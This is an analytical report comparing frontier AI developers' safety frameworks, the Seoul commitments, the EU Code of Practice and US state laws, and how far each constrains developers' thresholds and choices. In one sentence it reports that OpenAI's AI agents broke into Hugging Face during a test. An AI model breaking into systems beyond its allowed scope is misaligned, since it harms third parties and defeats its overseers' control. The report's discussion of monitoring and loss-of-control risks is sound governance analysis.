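The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight commitments. A signatory has to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. It also has to keep improving these methods, make people inside the company responsible for the commitments, report publicly on how it carries them out, and explain what part outsiders play. Companies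 without a framework had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish one.

The commitments explicitly let companies choose how to define a threshold. They can base it on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, intended setting or another factor, provided that someone could assess whether a model has crossed it. One company might act when a model can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. Another might act when it estimates that its model has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. Both would comply, but nobody could tell which threshold is stricter without knowing how likely a biology graduate with such a model is to kill 1,000 people.

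Much of the other wording contains hidden options. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

In the strictest promise, companies agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep its risk below the threshold. The UK government highlighted this promise in its press release. But each company sets its own threshold, so it can raise it. Another clause lets companies change their approach to all eight commitments as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

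### More frameworks with the same headings

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Four more companies signed the commitments later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework by December 2025.

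METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing roughly ten months after the deadline: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on people's devices. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

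METR read the 12 published frameworks and recorded which of nine elements each one contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 of 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 of 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 of 12 |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model) | 11 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
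| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 |

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. xAI had six and Cohere had four. The average was 7.4, down from nine for the three frameworks that METR examined in 2024. It fell because companies that previously had no framework published ones with fewer elements. Across all 20 signatories, counting those without a framework as zero, the share of elements in place rose from 15% to 49%.

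The count of headings in developers' safety frameworks is the clearest evidence that developers have become more alike since Seoul. The Seoul commitments may not be the only cause, because the idea of such frameworks had been spreading since 2023 and new rules in California and the EU also call for them. The count also gives a vague sentence the same weight as ten pages of tests. A missing heading doesn't always mean that a developer broke its commitment. Nvidia's framework, for example, has no capability thresholds in METR's sense but sorts models into risk categories, which the Seoul option may well allow.

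### What five frameworks cover

The next table compares five large American developers. Anthropic's entry comes from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the others come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Developer | Risks covered | How it defines thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | What a model can do or how people use it, with some numerical tests for automated research |
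| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | The minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | How far a model would uniquely enable particular catastrophic scenarios |
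| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | Mostly scores on benchmarks |

(Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

The five lists of risks have less in common than they did in December 2025. Cyberattacks were on all five then, but Anthropic's rewritten policy has no separate threshold for them, which leaves chemical and biological weapons as the only risk on every list. Anthropic may still test for cyber risks outside this policy. The rewrite also added sabotage by misaligned AI, which brought Anthropic's list closer to those of Google DeepMind and xAI.

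Developers also assign safety decisions to different people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. OpenAI relies on a Safety Advisory Group overseen by a board committee, and Google has an AGI Safety Council. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, suggest that these differences may partly reflect company structure, since AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google. At all three companies, the people responsible are employees or board members.

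Outside review varies at least as much. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if it covers a model above the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic, can also ask for one. OpenAI's framework mentions outside evaluations and stress tests, while Meta's mentions workshops where experts help identify new risks. Two companies can therefore both have "external input" even if one has outsiders examine a finished model and the other only asks them to suggest dangers to look for.

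### Similar words for different thresholds

Common thresholds should be easiest to find for biological weapons, because all five developers cover that risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a model that gives substantial help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such training, and OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice".

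However, developers use different baselines to measure how much a model would help an attacker. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which might mean comparing it with everything already on the market.

Suppose 5% of novices could make a known pathogen with the tools of 2021, 20% could with today's best AI models, and 25% could with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with 2021 but only five compared with what people can already use. If two companies required stronger safeguards for any model that added at least ten points, only the one using the 2021 baseline would have to strengthen them. The choice of baseline matters more each year, because a company that compares its model with current rivals may find that each new model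 adds little, even as the total danger grows.

The frameworks use words like "significantly" and "meaningful" rather than a figure such as ten points, so the explicit option also contains an unstated choice about what those words mean. AI developers differ in their criteria as well as their evidence, so we should expect them to disagree at least as much as the chemical authorities, whose criteria were similar.

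A good way to measure convergence would be to give every developer's safety team the same ten models and ask which ones would trigger stronger safeguards. If the teams' choices overlapped more each year, their thresholds would be converging even if they were still worded differently. Developers could run such a test without revealing how they trained their own models.

### How the frameworks compare with ISO standards

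In an Oxford-led project, Ziosi and 22 other researchers compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. They described similarities and gaps at each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards. They did not score the companies, so the results can't show whether the frameworks became more alike over time.

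Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in their terms, their processes and how companies carry them out. Most thresholds describe dangerous situations, and companies give little explanation of why they chose those thresholds. Aviation rules, by contrast, set a numerical limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

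A number like that would let outsiders compare companies. The AI frameworks rarely connect a capability to the probability and severity of harm, so it is unclear whether "High" at one company means as much danger as a similar label at another. Even one company's thresholds for different risks may not correspond to the same level of danger. But a precise number might not be much better if nobody can estimate it reliably, and AI developers have far less experience of AI catastrophes than airlines have of crashes.

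The ISO standards would push companies to define risk, justify their thresholds and explain how test results affect decisions. But organisations using them still set their own risk criteria, so all five developers could follow ISO 31000 carefully and keep five different thresholds for biological weapons. Following the standard would make these differences easier to see, as IFRS disclosures did for accounting policies, but would not remove them.

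AI companies' frameworks have some advantages over the ISO standards. Some use quick tests to decide when a model needs a deeper evaluation, a step that general risk standards rarely include. Companies can also revise their frameworks much faster than ISO, which reviews its standards every five years. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### What changed at Anthropic and OpenAI

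Whether differences have persisted is easiest to examine at companies that had a framework before the Seoul commitments. The comparison below is based on the companies' policies and published accounts of them, not on a study. It covers too few companies to show whether the Seoul commitments caused any of the changes.

| | Before Seoul | Latest published version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: if safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
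| Anthropic: safeguards for future models | Specific lists for each level of danger | Keep existing protections at least as strong, and set public goals for new ones |
| Anthropic: assessments | Fixed testing methods, every three months | Methods left open, with a risk report every three to six months |
| Anthropic: person responsible | Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| OpenAI: limit on releases | Nothing above "medium" risk | "High" capability with sufficient safeguards, and possibly "critical" risk if a rival has released a similar model |

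Anthropic's first policy revision after Seoul, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but relaxed much of the detail. For example, the original policy had required a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic tested and those that might be dangerous. Anthropic replaced this with informal estimates because it thought nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. It also added a threshold for AI that can do AI research.

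The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment, which applied if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits itself only to the first. The old pledge was never entirely unconditional, since Anthropic had always warned that it might change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

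Anthropic's description of the biological threshold hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of its policy. Both refer to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and give an undergraduate degree as an example, although the 2026 version covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A researcher who compared only the thresholds would conclude that Anthropic had kept its earlier practice, and would miss the weaker promise about what happens once the threshold is reached.

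Anthropic has also kept adjusting its thresholds, and three of the four revisions after February changed how it defines or measures one. For example, its threshold for automated research can be met if AI doubles the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of it had slowed. A reasonable argument for this is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the company bound by the threshold still decides what counts as crossing it.

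OpenAI's changes are harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model. The old and new levels are not directly comparable, because the new ones describe what a model can do rather than how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as setting stronger requirements for safeguards. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned AI inside the company, but argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards don't specify what level of assurance the safeguards must meet.

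In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and its new model Astra was approaching the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Safety* page includes no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. OpenAI changed its practice because of an accident, before its own framework or a common standard required it to.

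### If a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic dropped the old pledge because it thought one company pausing alone might make the world less safe. It reasoned that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

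Anthropic's new policy commits it to delay in two cases, both involving only models above the threshold for automated research. It will delay as needed if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

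Neither commitment applies if one competitor goes ahead without safeguards. Anthropic could still pause, but if it continued, it would have to publish its reasons. If those reasons depended heavily on the dangers other companies' models already posed, its board and the trust would have to approve the decision.

Requiring evidence about every competitor makes the condition hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, each with an 80% chance of having strong safeguards and being able to prove it. If these chances are independent, all four will meet the condition only about 41% of the time, so the commitment would usually not apply, even though most competitors were careful.

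Clauses like these can make companies more alike without making them safer. If every developer promises to match the others, they could all settle on strict safeguards or on weak ones. OpenAI's clause is riskier because a rival's release can lower OpenAI's requirements, whereas Anthropic's second commitment only raises requirements when others do well. Both clauses make a developer's practice depend on what others do, which supports the view that incentives matter more than the text of a common standard.

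It is also doubtful whether these clauses comply with the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below their thresholds, and made no exception for competition. The Seoul text lets them revise their approach because the science is still evolving, whereas Anthropic revised its approach mainly because of what its competitors might do. However, Anthropic published its reasons, as the text requires, and nobody has the authority to judge whether they were sufficient.

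### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a newsletter from an American non-profit, summarises its four commitments. Each company should:

- use internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment
- have an internal team oversee those controls
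- have an outside party assess these practices independently
- have an independent committee of the board receive reports from both.

The accord calls for outside review, while the Seoul text allows a company to explain that it has none. If companies followed the accord, some of the differences in who oversees safety would narrow. Each company would still choose its own thresholds and safeguards, however, so an outside assessor could check that controls exist but would have no common safety level to compare them with.

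*Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the document has only 308 words, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. A technical standard with the same wording would not bind anyone. The commentary also argues that all the signatories already had these layers of control. The Center for AI Safety also thinks the commitments go little further than existing ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

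The accord might matter more for its promise that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Competitors that agree to slow down or hold back products can break antitrust law, and Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow exemption. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise to meet could serve as one in practice, though a court might disagree.

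### A standards body run by developers

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

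It was still a plan in late September. OpenAI's list of safety posts up to 9 November includes no launch announcement, although the company might have announced one elsewhere.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes three main tasks for the proposed body: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. 李's Chinese summary of the original report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. That could close some of the covert options in the Seoul text, for instance by defining when a company needs outside evaluation.

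The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or leave this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that already does some testing. The companies had not agreed on who could join, and nobody had set out what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

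The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, but the comparison makes the new body seem stronger than it is. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, a government agency oversees it, and a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. A developer that left a purely voluntary authority might lose only some of its reputation.

### Should developers write the standard?

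The best argument for a standards body run by developers is that they know the most about their own models and can revise a standard quickly. Accountants had decades of experience with inventory and pensions before the IASB wrote rules on either, whereas AI developers may have to change their tests every few months. If a government fixed a detailed threshold in law, the threshold could be out of date before the law took effect.

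A common body could also help with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. Each developer would know what its rivals had to do, and certified auditors could check that they did it. In the earlier example, suppose that audits raised each competitor's chance of meeting Anthropic's condition from 80% to 95%. The chance that all four met it would rise from 41% to 81%, so Anthropic's commitment to delay would apply about twice as often without a change to its policy.

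Audits can only help with the companies they cover. Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download) were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. The authority would decide which models qualified. If a capable competitor stayed out, that company alone could still cause Anthropic's condition to fail, however carefully the members behaved.

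The main criticism is that three companies would write rules to suit themselves. They would have an obvious reason to permit the methods they already use, just as the IASB's predecessor kept national options to win enough votes. They might also choose requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Some people in the industry fear that the authority would exclude makers of open models from the discussions, and *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar argument about the White House accord. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it.

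These objections don't rule out a useful industry standard. Rules that are too expensive for small developers are a serious problem if those developers pose little risk, but exempting a developer just for being small would make less sense if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It would be better to base duties on what a model can do and let outsiders vote on the thresholds.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an OpenAI post, describes a more ambitious proposal. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and stop at each one until they could show that their safeguards were adequate. They would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a company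 would have to do to pass.

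## Whether legal backing removes developers' choices

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House accord contains a penalty for a developer that breaks its promises. Laws in the EU and several US states now require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. The EU can fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose AI up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These laws require developers to assess severe risks and report on them, but mostly let each developer decide how much risk to accept.

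### How the EU Code works

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model used more than 10^25 calculations in training. These companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not detail how to do this. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

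Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. The Commission also says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. This benefit is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with an EU harmonised standard. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code is meant to be a temporary measure until European standards take effect.

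A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show in another way that it meets them. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. Even a developer that rejects the Code may therefore have to measure itself against it, as engineers who reject the Eurocodes do in public tenders.

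Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. This makes options harder to remove than under IFRS, where a company that dislikes an amendment can't keep following the old text. A developer could refuse to sign a stricter Code, though it would presumably have to prove its compliance in another way.

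### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, Writer, Bria AI, Pleias, Linagora, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. A year earlier, Euronews had reported about 26 signatories (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025).

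Most of these companies probably don't make models advanced enough to need the Safety and Security chapter. The experts who drafted it assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would make such models, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. When it announced its decision in July 2025, it called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

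Four of the five large American developers compared in the previous section have therefore accepted the safety chapter. Meta is the exception. If its testing and safeguards move towards the Code as quickly as those of the other four, the Act itself is probably having more effect than signing the Code.

### What the safety chapter fixes and what it leaves open

The table sorts the chapter's main measures by who decides.

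| Subject | What every signatory must do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks to include, and which scenarios to study |
| Risk tiers | Define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached | Where each tier begins |
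| Decision to proceed | Continue only if the risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin | What counts as acceptable, and how large the margin is |
| Testing | Use state-of-the-art methods and, with two exceptions, qualified outside evaluators | Which tests to run and which evaluators to hire |
| Safeguards | Make them robust enough to withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use |
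| Security | Protect the model against insiders and against a team of about ten professionals with up to €1 million | Which stronger attackers to prepare for |
| Reports | Give the AI Office the full framework, and a report on each model by the time of its release | How much of this the public needs to see |
| Serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How much detail the severity of the incident calls for |

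The first row shows a real change. Chemical and biological weapons were the only risk that all five American developers covered in their own frameworks, and only Google DeepMind's framework covered manipulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have now agreed to define tiers for all four named risks, though they could do so in a separate document for the EU.

A risk tier is a level of danger that requires particular safeguards, so it serves the same purpose as a capability threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. It argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops them from changing that decision when they want to release a model.

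Legal backing only partly removes developers' choices, because the Code lets developers update their frameworks. They have to record what they changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A developer could still raise a tier shortly before a release, but it would have to explain the change to a regulator that can fine it.

Much of developers' remaining freedom comes from the word "appropriate", which the Code applies to scenarios, safety margins, safeguards and much else. The Code's glossary limits this covert option somewhat by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Under this definition, a developer can use best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

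"Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. If they all accepted a weak safeguard, it might qualify as best practice. But the Code requires model evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. One developer's better test could therefore raise the requirement for everyone else without a change to the text. This could narrow the range of developers' practices over time, provided that the AI Office keeps up with the research and enforces the higher requirement.

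A developer can also skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model".

A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exemption resembles the IFRS transition rules that let British companies carry old goodwill figures into their new accounts. It should matter less as developers release models far more capable than those of 2025.

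### How two developers could treat the same cyber risk

Cyberattacks are one of the four named risks, so every signatory has to assess them. In the invented case below, two developers with equally capable models both use a test of 100 simulated attacks.

| Step | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | Untrained criminals spread ransomware to thousands of firms | A skilled gang attacks a power grid |
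| Help given to the model in testing | Tools that those criminals could obtain | Custom tools and more computing time |
| Attacks completed | 40 | 50 |
| Safety margin | 5 | 10 |
| Score including the margin | 45 | 60 |
| Tier that requires stronger safeguards | 70 | 50 |
| Decision | Release to everyone | Release only to vetted users at first |

The Code requires testers to match the abilities of the attackers in the scenario, so A's choice of scenario partly explains its lower score. Both developers would also need to justify their margins and tiers. If the AI Office accepted those justifications, both would comply, although the public would get unrestricted access to only one of two equally dangerous models.

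To guarantee that both developers made the same decision, the Code would have to fix the tests, the margin and the tier. If it fixed only the tier, at 55, A's score of 45 would still be below it and B's score of 60 would still be above. If it fixed only the tests and the margin, both developers could score 60 and A would still be below its own tier of 70. Differences in evidence caused similar disagreements between the chemical authorities.

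The Code also lets developers express their final risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities and costs in euros. Someone comparing one developer's "moderate" with another's "1–2% chance of €500 million in damage" couldn't tell which developer thought its model was more dangerous.

The AI Office can notice such differences much more easily than the public because it receives each developer's unredacted report, including all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It could ask A why its tier is so much higher than B's. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

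### Did the Code copy what companies already did?

CSIS cites a 2025 report in which researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment. The drafters may have written down what the industry was already doing, in which case the Code would preserve existing practice. Or they may have chosen the best practices from different companies and required everyone to adopt them.

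A match between the Code and existing practice doesn't show whether the Code required developers to change what they do. Imagine three companies with one safety measure each. The first hires outside testers, the second limits early access to vetted users, and the third runs a reporting channel for staff. A code that required all three measures would match existing practice, but each company would still have to adopt two more.

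Some evidence suggests that the drafters did more than copy developers' existing practices. The Code requires tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, but five of the 12 frameworks that METR examined in December 2025 did not include them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The safety chapter may not apply to some of the companies in these figures, but the figures suggest that the leading developers' practices were far from universal.

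The argument over outside evaluators also suggests that the drafters did more than record common practice, because that would have left much less to argue about. Industry representatives said the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, said companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final Code keeps the requirement but adds the two exceptions.

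Another explanation, from CSIS, is that the rules and the companies' frameworks developed together. Bengio supported an earlier California bill before he worked on the Code. Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of company frameworks with ISO standards, was a vice-chair of another drafting group. The same few companies commented on most of the proposals. Some may also have changed their frameworks because they expected regulation, so part of the match could be an early effect of the rules.

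A comparison of documents can't establish whether the chosen practices are sound. Companies may all use a test because it is cheap or because it rarely delays a release. Researchers would need evidence that a measure prevents harm, or at least that it finds dangerous capabilities that other tests miss.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now ask for documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It can also cut off a company's access to the EU market, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply.

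On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets:

- The first asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

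The Commission was reviewing replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't mean that any company has broken the law. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that new enforcement action on 2 December concerned apps that create fake nude images. That action was unrelated to the Code.

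The AI Office may already have narrowed one covert option. The Code has no exception like OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases, but its flexible wording might let a developer argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available. The AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses with the signatories on 17 July 2026. The Office said that developers could use them only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

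This resembles the European Central Bank's guide to the options in banking law. In both cases, a regulator has limited a choice without changing the text. The AI Office's limit is less complete because the office hasn't settled how to decide whether a rival's model really is riskier, so nobody will know how strict the rule is until a developer tries to rely on it.

How far the Code narrows the range of developers' practices will depend heavily on the AI Office's staffing and willingness to act, just as the gains from IFRS depended on enforcement. The Office is adding 38 staff, and a panel of 60 independent experts will advise it. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI safety unit alone. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 calculations might soon cover hundreds of models, which would spread the staff thinly unless the Commission changed the threshold.

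Political pressure could also affect enforcement. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence, while a Commission official spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with developers. President Trump had just threatened the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The AI Office might therefore hesitate to fine an American developer over a tier that the Code let the developer set.

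### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what their thresholds are and how they reduce the risks. Developers can remove sensitive details from the public version. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure but adds annual independent audits. The table sets the three beside the EU Code and draws mainly on CSIS's comparison.

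| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Outside assessment | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
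| Manipulation as a named risk | Yes | No | No | No |

The California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model that used more than 10^26 calculations in training, ten times the EU's threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold and about 15 more between the EU and American thresholds. The real numbers are probably higher, since developers often don't disclose how much computing they used.

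SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework, and California can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow it. This makes the developer's written promises legally enforceable, which the Seoul commitments never did, but how much they restrict the developer depends on what it wrote.

One developer might promise not to release any model that completes more than half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Another might promise to "consider additional safeguards where appropriate". If both release a model that completes 60% of the attacks, the first has broken its promise, while the second can say it considered more safeguards and decided against them. A law that holds developers to their own promises can therefore punish the more careful developer. It also gives every developer a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones.

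Publishing the frameworks partly reduces this problem. Customers, journalists and legislators can see which frameworks are vague, and a developer that weakens its own may have to defend the change in public. The laws also require every covered developer to address the same minimum set of risks, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but they do not set a common level of safety.

Legislators tried to go further by requiring outside assessment. California's bill gained such a requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote, and an early version of New York's bill also contained one. Illinois kept its requirement, so it will be the best test of whether audits narrow the differences between developers.

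If auditors compare a developer mainly with its own framework, two developers with very different thresholds could both pass, as very different factories can under ISO 14001. Audits could still help with covert options, because a firm that audits several developers would see how each interprets a phrase such as "significant help to an attacker" and might start to question the most lenient reading. That would be easier if Illinois required auditors to publish the test scores that triggered each safeguard.

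A developer that operates in all these places might also write one framework to satisfy the strictest rules, since keeping several would cost more. If so, the EU's four named risks could shape frameworks in the US. However, CSIS doubts that European influence explains the similarities so far, and a developer could instead add a European annex.

### Could a federal law override the states?

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and proposed limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges to block them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

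Congress had not passed an AI safety law by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. An executive order that month only created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models, and the September accord is also voluntary. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

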